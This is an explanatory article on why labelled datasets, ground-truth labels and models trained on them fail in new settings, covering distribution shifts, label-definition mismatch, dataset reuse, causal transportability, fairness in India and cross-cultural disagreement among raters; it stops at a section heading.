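# When datasets and ground-truth labels fail outside the setting they were made in

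## What does it mean for a dataset to fail in a new setting?

A labelled dataset is a collection of examples, each with an answer attached, called a label. The examples might be photographs labelled with the names of the objects in them, online comments labelled "offensive" or "not offensive", or patient records labelled with a diagnosis. A person who assigns labels is a rater. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from labelled datasets, and developers also use these datasets to measure how well the systems work. Developers call the labels they treat as correct the ground truth, even when some are wrong.

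People at a particular institution assign those labels by local rules, and the resulting model is often used somewhere else. The source setting is where the data or model was produced, and the target setting is where it is used. Two kinds of problem can arise in the target setting. First, the model may be given patients or photographs of a kind that was rare in its training data, though each should still get the label it would have had in the source setting. Second, the same case may need a different label in the target setting. More examples of the rare kind, wherever they come from, can help with the first problem, but more examples from the source setting cannot help with the second, because they have the source setting's labels.

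Suppose Hospital A builds a triage model, a program that uses a patient's first readings to estimate how likely they are to be seriously ill, so that nurses know whom to see first. Hospital B, in another region, then installs the model.

### Making the dataset and training the model

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes data collection as choosing a population, then picking and measuring the features (the inputs) and the labels. For example, Hospital A chooses 10,000 past visits to its emergency department. The inputs are each patient's age, temperature, heart rate and blood pressure on arrival. Two senior doctors read each finished record and label the patient "seriously ill" or not.

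All of these choices leave something out. The data don't include people who went to another hospital or what the ambulance crew did on the way. The doctors' reading is slow and expensive, so a hospital short of time might instead use something already in its computer, such as whether the patient went to intensive care. That would be a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing of interest. Suresh and Guttag give the examples of an arrest as a proxy for a crime and a painkiller prescription as a proxy for pain.

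Training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. The finished model turns a new patient's readings into a risk between 0 and 1, which is strictly the chance that hospital A's doctors would have written "seriously ill" on the record. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) makes the same point about tumour outlines that radiologists draw by hand. A model trained on these outlines learns to reproduce how the radiologists draw rather than the true anatomy.

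To score the model, the developers hold back some of the 10,000 records as a test set and compare the model's outputs with the labels there. The same doctors labelled the test set and the training data. If they tended to underrate illness in the young, the model will have learned to do the same, and the test will count those errors as correct. External validation is stricter because it tests the finished model on labelled data from a setting that did not supply its training data. This check isn't possible in everyday use, because new patients arrive without ground-truth labels. Performance after deployment is therefore "difficult (or impossible) to assess", as Castro and colleagues put it, although some tests can compare the incoming readings with the old ones.

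### What the scores measure

A risk score such as 0.3 triggers an action only if it is above a threshold that someone has chosen. Here the action is a flag on the nurse's screen. Three measures describe the flags. Sensitivity is the share of seriously ill patients whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged patients who are seriously ill. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated among patients grouped by their true condition. The nurse sees only the flag and doesn't yet know that condition, so PPV is the more direct guide to how likely a flagged patient is to be seriously ill.

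Choosing a threshold is partly a judgement about how bad false alarms are compared with missed cases. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that acting at a risk of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for every true case. Hospital B might reasonably accept fewer if it has fewer nurses, so a threshold can be unsuitable in a new setting even when the predicted risks are right.

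Two further scores use the predicted risks themselves. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model gives a random ill patient a higher risk than a random patient who is not ill; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures how well the model ranks patients, which statisticians call discrimination. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30 in 100 should turn out to be seriously ill. A model can do well on one score and badly on the other. If a programming error divided every risk by 100, the patients would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would not change, but no patient would reach a 10% threshold.

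### Three ways the settings can differ

X stands for the readings the model receives and Y for the label. P(X) is how often each combination of readings occurs, P(Y) is how often each label occurs, and P(Y|X) is the chance of a label given the readings. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) set out the standard definitions in these terms in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*.

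Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, hospital B's patients may be older than hospital A's, but an 80-year-old with the same readings is equally likely to be seriously ill at either hospital. The model can still do worse at hospital B if hospital A treated few 80-year-olds, because it had little data on them to learn from. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) points out that AUROC can also fall even when every predicted risk is correct, because similar patients are hard to rank. The repairs are fairly well understood. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) suggests giving more weight to source records that resemble the target's when the difference is small, and collecting and labelling new cases when the target has kinds of case that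 are missing from the source.

Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), the share of patients who are seriously ill, while seriously ill patients look the same in both places, and so do patients who are not. Many authors call it label shift, which is confusing because the meaning of the label has not changed. Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in both hospitals. Hospital A is a referral centre where 20% of arrivals are seriously ill, compared with 2% at hospital B.

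| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 200 | 20 |
| Ill and flagged (80%) | 160 | 16 |
| Not ill | 800 | 980 |
| Not ill but flagged (10%) | 80 | 98 |
| All flags | 240 | 114 |
| PPV | 67% | 14% |

Two in three patients the model flags at hospital A are seriously ill, but only one in seven are at hospital B, even though the model is the same. This share, the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on the prevalence π of serious illness at each hospital: PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

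Calibration suffers in the same way. If a set of readings appears in 20% of ill patients and 5% of the others, then 40 ill patients and 40 others per 1,000 have those readings at hospital A, and the model learns a risk of 50%. At hospital B, 4 ill patients and 49 others per 1,000 have them, so the true risk is under 8%. Prevalence shift therefore changes P(Y|X) too, but anyone who knows the new prevalence can calculate the change and correct for it.

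The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as prevalence changes, which may not hold in real hospitals. According to *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to evidence for medical tests, they stay the same only if the populations are similar and both places use the same reference standard, the test or judgement that determines who is ill. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* adds that a test developed among hospital patients suspected of having a disease will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity when used for screening in general practice. If hospital B's figures were 0.70 and 0.95, its PPV would be 22%, which is higher than 14% but still far below 67%.

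In theory, the way a model's performance changes in a new setting gives a clue to the cause, but in practice the clue is weak. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) distinguishes two cases. When the inputs cause the outcome, as in many forecasts of a patient's future, a change in the mix of inputs alters discrimination but not calibration. When the illness causes the inputs, as in much diagnosis, a change in prevalence alters calibration but not discrimination. However, Butler and colleagues consider it usual in healthcare for several shifts to occur at once. In medical imaging, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a change in the look of the images can also affect a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence.

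Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same readings go with a different label, or with the same label at a different probability. The term is most useful for the change that remains after adjusting for prevalence, because that change has no simple correction. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) cites earlier work that found concept shift to be the main contributor to lost performance across a wide range of real shifts.

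### Two causes of concept shift that look alike

Suppose 100 patients at each hospital arrive with identical readings, and 40 of them are labeled "seriously ill" at hospital A but only 20 at hospital B. The model, which learned from hospital A, gives each patient a 40% risk, twice the rate in hospital B's records.

One explanation is that patients' outcomes really are different at hospital B. Perhaps its ambulance crews start treatment on the way to the hospital, and half of the patients who would have become seriously ill never do. The model's predictions are then wrong for hospital B, and retraining it on hospital B's records is the right fix.

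The other explanation is that the label records something else. Perhaps 40 of the 100 are seriously ill at hospital B as well, but its database records patients as "seriously ill" only if they reach an intensive care bed within a day, and there are beds for only half of them. The model's 40% would then be correct. This is label-definition mismatch, where labels with the same name record different things in the two settings. Retraining on hospital B's records would do harm in this case, because it would teach the model to overlook seriously ill patients who didn't get a bed.

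Both stories produce the same table of readings and labels, so no analysis of that table alone can tell them apart. Butler and colleagues write that different causes of a change in P(Y|X) leave "the same statistical signature" and need different solutions. In their invented example, the inputs change too, because two hospitals use different monitoring equipment and the same patient produces different readings on each. The analysts reweight the data, which doesn't help, when they should have recalibrated the measurements.

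Castro and colleagues gave an early formal account of label-definition mismatch, which they called "annotation shift". It occurs when raters in different places would tend to label the same item differently. They list three likely causes: slightly different labelling policies, different grading scales and differences in raters' experience. They see no clear technical solution without assumptions about how the labelling changed, and they expect that someone may have to relabel part of the data.

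A mismatch can arise without anyone making a mistake. If hospital B is two hours' drive from the nearest surgeon, its doctors may be right to mark as seriously ill a patient whom hospital A's doctors would safely leave waiting. Hospital B's label is then the one to trust, unlike in the case of the missing beds. To decide which label to trust, we need to know how each hospital produced its labels and what the model is for.

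Mismatch can also be mistaken for a milder problem. Under the intensive care rule, hospital B's recorded rate of serious illness would be half its true rate, and an analyst who saw only the totals might mistake this for a prevalence shift and correct for it. A category missing from one dataset can have a similar effect. In simulations, *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) found that a missing category produced an apparent prevalence shift among those that remained. Averages can hide the problem entirely. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) imagine a model with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. Few people would investigate that gap, but accuracy may still have fallen sharply for one group of patients. They then ask whether the cause is how the second hospital records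 certain diseases (a difference in labels) or which medicines it prescribes (a difference in the world).

### Accurate predictions that do not help

Suppose the model has the same sensitivity, specificity, PPV and calibration at hospital B as at hospital A, and the labels mean the same thing. At hospital A, a nurse responds to a flag within minutes, but at hospital B one nurse covers the whole department at night and the flag appears on a screen in another room. The predictions are as good as at hospital A, but the patients are no better off. Suresh and Guttag classify this kind of problem as "deployment bias", in which people act on a model's outputs in ways its developers did not account for.

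*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that staffing can change even the correct threshold. In its example, an algorithm perfectly ranks 100 people by how much each would gain from a service, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person without a flag asks for the service with probability 0.1, and a flag raises that to 0.6. Flagging the top 40 people produces 30 requests on average (24 from those with flags and 6 from the rest). If the service has 40 places, that leaves 10 unfilled, so it should flag 60 people. If it has 10 places and fills them at random from the requests, people who would gain little take places from people who would gain more, so it should flag only 30.

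Of the two errors, leaving capacity idle causes the larger loss in this example. On these assumptions, moving from 40 flags to 60 when places are plentiful raises the total gain from about 21 to 26, while moving from 40 to 30 when places are scarce raises it only from 7.0 to 7.1. A hospital that copied its threshold from a busier one could incur the larger loss without it appearing in any score.

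Metrics such as sensitivity and PPV compare predictions with labels and don't measure what happens to patients after the model flags them. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, conclude that such metrics, when calculated from past records, track a model's benefit to patients only under certain assumptions about the intervention it triggers. They found that without data from an actual intervention, evaluations either fail to estimate anything meaningful, depend on strong assumptions, or yield at most a best-case bound. Learning whether the model helps patients at hospital B requires comparing their outcomes with and without it.

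## Why are datasets and models reused far from where they were made?

Hospital B could avoid many of these problems by labelling its own records and training its own model, but that would take longer than reusing Hospital A's existing model. If two doctors each spent five minutes on each of 10,000 records, the labelling alone would take nearly 1,700 hours, about a working year for one person.

### Cost, comparison and reusable code

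*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) points out that large datasets take so much time and labour that poorer institutions may be unable to make them, and that researchers get less credit for careful data work than for new algorithms. Only a few organisations have access to some kinds of data, such as the logs of self-driving cars. Reuse also reduces the need to collect more data and lets researchers track their progress, according to *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for brain-inspired computing.

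Researchers usually compare their models using a benchmark, a shared dataset paired with a scoring rule. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) trace the practice to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored shared tests. Researchers who had been updating their results twice a year could now check an idea every hour. Koch and colleagues argue that researchers also gain credibility by competing on a widely recognised dataset, even when one closer to the problem would be a better test.

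Programmers' training also encourages reuse. Selbst, boyd and colleagues write in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that computer scientists learn to prize code that works anywhere, and so aim for tools that don't depend on a social setting. Machine learning makes this easy because it sorts problems by their mathematical form. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will default or an employee will do badly is in each case a yes-or-no problem, so the same software appears to suit all three.

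After enough reuse, a dataset's origin can stop mattering to the people who use it. The Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, for example, contains medical data from a Native American community. According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), researchers have used it thousands of times as a "toy" exercise for classification software.

### How common reuse is

Koch and colleagues measured dataset reuse in Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine learning research. For each of 133 research tasks, such as image generation, they calculated what share of dataset uses involved data made for another task, and what share of the different datasets used were made for the task itself. The table gives the median across tasks in each field.

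| Field | Use of datasets borrowed from other tasks | Datasets created for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methodology | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

As the top row shows, researchers working on a typical task create most of the datasets available for it but mostly use datasets borrowed from other tasks. In image generation, only 7.5% of papers tested their models on data developed for image generation. Twelve institutions, mainly Western, introduced the datasets that account for more than half of the 43,140 uses in the sample.

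These figures count moves between research tasks, not between countries or hospitals. They also mix datasets relabelled for the new task with datasets reused unchanged. They are good evidence that reuse is routine, but they don't measure how often it does harm. Koch and colleagues also say that sharing data has been central to the field's advances.

More recent counts also show frequent reuse. In research that uses data about students, *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that 116 of 172 open datasets (67%) came from an earlier publication. In brain-inspired computing, *LAND* found that researchers cite about 14 datasets for every new one they release. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the AI behind chatbots. About 43% reused data from an earlier benchmark, and 39% included questions chosen because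 they were easy to get.

Bean and colleagues show how a reused question can keep features of the setting it was written for. The AIME is an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions therefore wouldn't predict how well it does with larger numbers. The questions are a poor sample of the mathematics people might want a model to do, even though their answers are all correct.

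Some benchmarks are presented as general, which encourages wide reuse. Raji and colleagues examine ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that one of its creators described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Its categories come from WordNet, an English-language word database other researchers built for another purpose. An audit of the 2011 version traced 45% of the images to the United States, 1% to China and 1.2% to India. GLUE, a test of "general language understanding", covers only English, and its creators picked the tasks from 30 proposals after an informal survey of colleagues. Companies nevertheless cite scores on such benchmarks in their marketing as evidence of what a product can do. Raji and colleagues don't think a bigger collection would solve this, because every dataset reflects choices about what to include. They would use benchmarks only for specific,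 well-described tasks.

### Three frames and five traps

Selbst and colleagues wrote about fairness in machine learning, but much of their argument applies to any label. They first distinguish three frames by how much a designer considers when judging a system. In the algorithmic frame, the designer takes the inputs and labels as given and asks how well the model predicts the labels from the inputs. Hospital A's developers used this frame when they scored their model against the doctors' labels. In the data frame, the designer also questions the inputs and labels, and might ask whether the doctors underrated illness in young patients. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions around the model, such as the nurse who sees the flag and the managers who decide how many beds to open.

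They then describe five "traps" that designers fall into when they leave out too much. One of these, the framing trap, is failing to model the whole system in which a property such as fairness is supposed to hold. For example, a developer may guarantee that a court's risk score treats racial groups alike at certain thresholds, but the guarantee can fail if judges follow the score only some of the time.

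The formalism trap is expecting a mathematical definition to capture the full meaning of a social concept. Firing someone because of their race breaks US law, but firing the same person for another reason may not. The outcome is the same, so a fairness measure based only on outcomes can't distinguish the two cases.

Designers fall into the ripple effect trap when they overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. Selbst and colleagues cite the sociologist Steve Barley, who studied the arrival of CT scanners in two otherwise identical hospitals. Radiologists and technicians were already competing for power, and they began to compete over who would manage the scanners and who would interpret the results.

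Finally, the solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. For example, a government that wants to jail fewer people before trial could release those charged with non-violent crimes by default instead of building a better risk score.

### The portability trap

The remaining trap, the portability trap, is closest to the problem of hospital B. Designers fall into it when they reuse a tool in a social context it was not designed for, without seeing how it may mislead or do harm there. Selbst and colleagues illustrate it with the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had thought about different electrical sockets, but not about how villagers might share a generator or how people would meter and pay for the electricity. Akrich called such built-in expectations about use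 a "script", and a script works only where the equipment and practices it assumes are in place.

Careful design doesn't remove this problem and can make it worse. If a designer studies one court closely, models how its judges respond to scores, and chooses assumptions that are true there, the resulting tool may not fit another court because it was tailored to the first.

Some of those assumptions are about the labels. One common approach to fairness assumes that the recorded data are close to the facts. Another assumes that different groups are actually similar in what matters for the task, so a recorded difference between them is suspect. Either assumption may be reasonable in one place and wrong in another, as the first is under hospital B's intensive care rule.

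Moving a tool from hiring to criminal justice is clearly risky, but Selbst and colleagues add that even two courts may differ too much for a tool to transfer well, because local concerns about fairness differ. Some jurisdictions restrict how judges may respond to a risk score, while others leave the response to the judge. A tool's purpose can also change after a local election, when a new government might take a tool that its predecessor adopted to release more people and use it to keep people in jail.

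Selbst and colleagues rely on examples and sociological theory, which are enough to show a real risk that tools will fail when they move between courts. They don't measure how often this happens. They also write that fair outcomes "will always be disrupted" when software moves to a different context, but their evidence doesn't show that this always happens.

### Is context more than a shift in the data?

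Machine learning researchers address the portability trap with domain adaptation, a family of methods for adjusting a model from a source setting to a target setting. Selbst and colleagues accept that it offers "a limited degree of portability", but they object that it represents context merely as a shift in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of features and labels, or how often each combination of readings and label occurs. They think this leaves out too much of what can change between social settings.

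For some purposes, P(X, Y) is all a hospital needs. If hospital B knew how often every combination of readings and label occurred among its patients, it could calculate the model's sensitivity, PPV and calibration against those labels exactly. A medical, legal or cultural change can affect those scores only by changing P(X, Y), so a purely statistical method can detect a drop in measured accuracy even when the cause is social.

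The objection is much stronger for explaining the drop or deciding what to do about it. The ambulance crews and the missing beds could result in the same P(X, Y) but call for opposite responses, and we can't tell from P(X, Y) whether a nurse acts on the flags.

Hospital B could record more variables, such as how many beds are free and how many nurses are on duty. The data would then capture more of the context, but the analyst would still need to know what causes what.

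### Drawing the differences

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, offer a way to express such causal knowledge mathematically. They complain that researchers list the many things that could go wrong when applying a finding to a new population, but seldom state the assumptions that would justify doing so. They ask when researchers can apply an experiment's result to a population they can only observe, and call this transportability.

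Their main example has three variables. Researchers in Los Angeles run a randomised trial of a treatment, X, and record the outcome, Y, and each person's age, Z. They want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the answer is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over the ages z.

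The star marks New York, and do(x) means that the researchers assign the treatment instead of letting people choose it. The trial in Los Angeles provides the effect at each age, and New York's population figures provide the share of people at each age. Suppose that 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones recover with the treatment. If half the people in Los Angeles and three quarters of New Yorkers are older, 60% would recover in Los Angeles and 50% in New York.

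Now suppose that nobody recorded age, and that Z is instead a score for language skill. The skill has no effect on treatment or recovery, but older people tend to have more of it. In Los Angeles, 80% of older people and 20% of younger people score high, which makes 50% overall. In New York, 65% score high. There are at least two possible reasons:

- New Yorkers are the same ages as people in Los Angeles but learn sooner, so that half of the younger ones score high. The difference in language scores is then irrelevant, and the recovery rate is 60%, as in Los Angeles.
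- Three quarters of New Yorkers are older, and skill rises with age just as it does in Los Angeles. The recovery rate is then 50%.

An analyst who put language scores into the formula in place of ages would get about 56%, which is wrong in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim stress that the recorded variables can't show which case applies, because that depends on age, which nobody measured. They conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion". They agree with Selbst and colleagues on this point, but derive it mathematically.

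In their method, the analyst draws a diagram before calculating anything. Arrows run from each cause to its effect: from age to recovery, from treatment to recovery, and from age to language skill. The analyst then adds a square pointing at each variable where the two populations might differ. A square pointing at age means that the cities have different age distributions, and one pointing at language skill means that people in the two cities acquire the skill differently. If no square points at recovery, the analyst is assuming that people of the same age respond to the treatment alike in both cities.

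The analyst then tries to derive the effect in New York using the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions about interventions. The diagram determines when each rule applies. The goal is an expression in which every term that depends on the differences between the cities can be estimated from observations in New York, without an experiment. The other terms come from the trial. In the age example, researchers need only the age distribution from New York. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that if no such expression exists, the effect isn't transportable under those assumptions.

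A different diagram can lead to a different formula. If Z is a marker in the blood that the treatment changes, the analyst can no longer weight the results by how common each marker level is in New York as a whole. Under the assumptions Pearl and Bareinboim make for this case, the analyst should instead use how common each level is among New Yorkers who received the treatment. If squares point at every variable, the Los Angeles trial doesn't help, and researchers must work out the effect from New York's data alone.

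The method therefore requires researchers to have a causal diagram and to know in advance which mechanisms the two populations share. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that the second requirement demands more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram does. Datasets also commonly differ in how researchers chose their samples, but Pearl and Bareinboim leave those differences to related work.

At hospital B, an analyst who thought the ambulance crews explained the difference would draw a square pointing at the patients' illness, while one who suspected the beds would point it at the recorded label. Drawing the square makes their disagreement explicit and shows what follows if either is right, but someone still has to find out about the beds. The method also only partly answers Selbst and colleagues, because it can represent a court's rules or a hospital's staffing but can't determine what "fair"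 ought to mean where people disagree about it.

### When the assumptions fail: India

Both domain adaptation and causal diagrams usually assume that each record describes one person and that the relevant people are in the data. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, found that neither assumption is safe in India. They studied AI systems already in use there and interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts who worked with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice.

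Many apps in India identify a user by phone number. *Non-portability of Algorithmic Fairness in India* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same project, mentions that women share SIM cards. Other people have several SIM cards or change numbers often. A model may then treat people who share a number as one customer, and a person who has used several numbers as several customers.

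Labels can also be attached to the wrong person. One interviewee had studied women who took out and repaid loans in male relatives' names because they expected credit scoring to be biased against women. A lender that trained a model on those records would attribute the women's repayments to the men. This label-definition mismatch occurs in data from the target setting itself, so collecting local data would not be enough to fix it.

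Other people are missing from the data altogether because they have no internet access. At the time of the study, they made up about half of India's population and were mainly women, rural communities and Adivasis, the country's indigenous peoples. Several interviewees also worried about apps that use reports from users to rate an area's safety. The users were mostly middle class and tended to mark slums and the neighbourhoods of Muslims and Dalits (the lowest-ranked people in the caste system) as unsafe, so the police might patrol those areas more heavily.

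A fairness test designed in the United States may also check the wrong groups. Most fairness research covers race and gender, but in India caste and religion are major grounds for discrimination. The clues that reveal a person's group also differ. An Indian surname can indicate caste or religion, but a postcode is often a weaker clue than in the West, because slums and expensive houses may share one. Some clues mean different things in different parts of India. One computer scientist said that owning a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but marks out the richest person in a rural town.

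Interviews like these can't show how common each problem is or how much it reduces accuracy. Sambasivan and colleagues chose people for their expertise, not as a representative sample. But the interviews still give a developer who is about to rely on phone numbers enough reason to check the assumption.

Sambasivan and colleagues argue that localising only the model, by keeping Western methods but using Indian data and Indian groups, can be "window dressing". They describe a facial recognition service, used by police in eight Indian states, whose makers tried to reduce bias by retraining a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars. But these film stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned, conventionally attractive and able-bodied.

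Choosing better photographs would fix only part of the problem. Several interviewees said that AI systems had removed the local officials and front-line workers who used to help marginalised people when something went wrong. If a central server stops someone's welfare payment, they may not know why or whom to ask. Sambasivan and colleagues want Indian datasets and tests for caste bias. They also want the affected communities to help decide which problems a system should address, and journalists, courts and civil society groups to be able to hold its makers to account.

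## Do people in different countries give the same item the same label?

Raters in two countries may disagree about a label even if the dataset covers the right people and attaches each record to the right person. This is most likely when the label is a judgement, such as whether a comment is offensive or a chatbot's answer is unsafe. No later event settles whether a comment was offensive, whereas doctors can sometimes check a diagnosis against what later happened to the patient. Developers usually ask several raters and treat the most common answer as the ground truth.

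To learn whether labels depend on the country, researchers need to show the same items to raters in each one. The inputs are then identical, so covariate shift can't explain a difference in the labels. The difference must come from concept shift or from chance, since any two groups will disagree about some items.

### The same posts in several countries

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), Lee, Jung and colleagues asked raters in Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and South Africa whether 1,580 English-language social media posts were hate speech. Five raters in each country judged each post, and their majority answer became that country's label. In the resulting dataset, CREHate, all five countries had the same label for only 56.2% of the posts. One post from Singapore complained that Malays act "holier than thou".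 Most of the Australian and British raters called it hateful, but most of the Singaporeans did not.

On average, a pair of countries gave the same majority label to 78.8% of posts. Agreement was highest between Australia and the UK (83.7%) and lowest between Singapore and South Africa (74.0%). These numbers alone don't show a national difference, because two panels of five from the same country would also disagree sometimes. Lee and colleagues therefore drew two panels of five at random from each post's 25 labels, regardless of nationality, and compared their majority votes. Over 100,000 repetitions, the random panels agreed on about 81% of posts on average.

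Most of the disagreement between countries would appear between any two small panels of raters. Nationality adds about 2 percentage points of disagreement on average, but 7 points for Singapore and South Africa, far more than chance would explain. Some of that gap may come from recruitment, since Lee and colleagues found raters through one online service in Singapore, another in the US, and a third in the other three countries.

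In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate about 4,500 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each comment received at least three ratings from each of eight regions. Raters in China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different ratings from the rest.

Raters also differed in how often they said they did not understand a comment. They said so about 6% of the time in North America, Western Europe and Oceania, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese-influenced region that the study calls the Sinosphere. All of them had reported good English, and it seems unlikely that people in the mainly English-speaking regions understood English comments less well. Perhaps raters elsewhere were more reluctant to admit confusion, in which case some of their ratings are guesses.

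### How much does culture explain?

Raters in two countries may also differ in age, gender or ethnicity, so a national difference isn't necessarily cultural. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) tried to separate these influences. They searched for safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where the raters came from, but only eight of 1,062 candidate records qualified.

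Three of the eight were CREHate, D3CODE and DICES. DICES is a 2023 dataset in which 119 people in the US and India rated the safety of 990 chatbot conversations. DIVE and CulturalFrames contain ratings of AI-generated images, and PRISM contains ratings of chatbot conversations. The other two were NLPositionality, on hate speech, and Severity, on how upsetting people find 66 harmful topics.

Saakyan and colleagues measured culture with the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries according to their residents' answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance and political participation. Countries with similar values and histories form a cultural zone. The zones don't always follow geography. The Philippines, for example,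 is in the Latin American zone.

They then fitted a multilevel model, a statistical model that separates differences between raters from differences between items. In simplified notation, the rating that rater i gives item j is

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + Cᵢ + Dᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- β₀ is the average rating in a reference group, such as young men in the English-speaking zone.
- Cᵢ is the amount to add or subtract for the rater's cultural zone.
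- Dᵢ does the same for the rater's age, gender and, where known, ethnicity.
- uᵢ is the rater's personal tendency to give high or low ratings to everything.
- vⱼ is how harmful the item seems to raters in general.
- εᵢⱼ is whatever is left, such as a slip or this rater's particular reaction to this item.

For yes-or-no ratings, a version of the same model predicts the odds of a "yes". Saakyan and colleagues fitted the model with and without Cᵢ. Including Cᵢ improved the fit by more than expected by chance in six of the eight datasets, even with demographics already in the model. The exceptions were DIVE and NLPositionality, and 97% of NLPositionality's raters came from a single zone.

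The improvement was real but small. On average, cultural zone explained about 5% of the variance in uᵢ, the differences between raters, which is about as much as demographics explained. That average depends heavily on CulturalFrames, where the figure was 18%. Across the other seven datasets, the average was about 3%. In CulturalFrames, raters from each culture saw different items, so it is harder to tell whether the raters were stricter or their items were more harmful.

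In D3CODE, raters in the African-Islamic zone scored comments 0.30 points higher on the five-point scale than raters in the English-speaking zone did, and raters in the Confucian zone scored them 0.19 points lower. Raters within a zone differed by more than that, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 points.

However, this model can miss cultural differences because Cᵢ moves all of a zone's ratings by the same amount. If raters in one zone are stricter about insults to religion but more relaxed about swearing, the two differences could cancel out in Cᵢ and end up in εᵢⱼ, which accounts for more than half of the variance in D3CODE. A zone can also group countries whose raters disagree. In CREHate, Singapore and South Africa agreed with each other least but fall into the same zone, and adding zone alone to the model did not improve the fit. Dividing the map into quadrants separates the two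 countries, and adding culture then improved the fit.

### Items that only one group finds unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked at items one by one. They sorted raters into the four quadrants of the map and estimated H, the probability that most people in a quadrant would call the item unsafe. The estimate accounts for small numbers of raters. If all five raters in a quadrant say "unsafe", H is 98%, but if two out of three do, it is only 69%. To get the probability that one quadrant alone finds the item unsafe, they multiplied H for that quadrant by (1 − H) for each of the others. If the result was above 0.5, they called the item culturally sensitive.

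One such item in D3CODE was a comment that began "Disgusting!" and asked how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. The score is 0.98. A dataset without raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant would have labelled the comment safe.

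| Dataset | Items compared | Culturally sensitive (score above 0.5) | Score above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 887 | 13.9% | 5.6% |
| DICES | 990 | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| CREHate | 1,562 | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| D3CODE | 4,453 | 10.9% | 3.4% |
| Severity | 66 | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The main result is that roughly 10% of items would be called safe although one cultural group finds them unsafe. This is a share of all items, not of the unsafe ones. It is probably too high for ordinary content, partly because Davani and colleagues deliberately chose many comments that earlier raters had disagreed about. Saakyan and colleagues also counted any rating above the lowest as "unsafe" for most of the datasets with graded scales.

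Two quadrants can also appear to disagree by chance. Suppose everyone in both quadrants has the same 30% chance of calling an item unsafe, and each quadrant has three raters, the minimum the method allows. The item would still look culturally sensitive about 17% of the time. With a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.5, this would happen only 2% of the time. Most panels were larger than three, but some of the 10% is probably noise. The stricter threshold lowers the average across the datasets to 3.4%, but it also misses some real differences where there are few raters. Saakyan and colleagues call their results a rough estimate.

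### Why a more diverse pool is not enough

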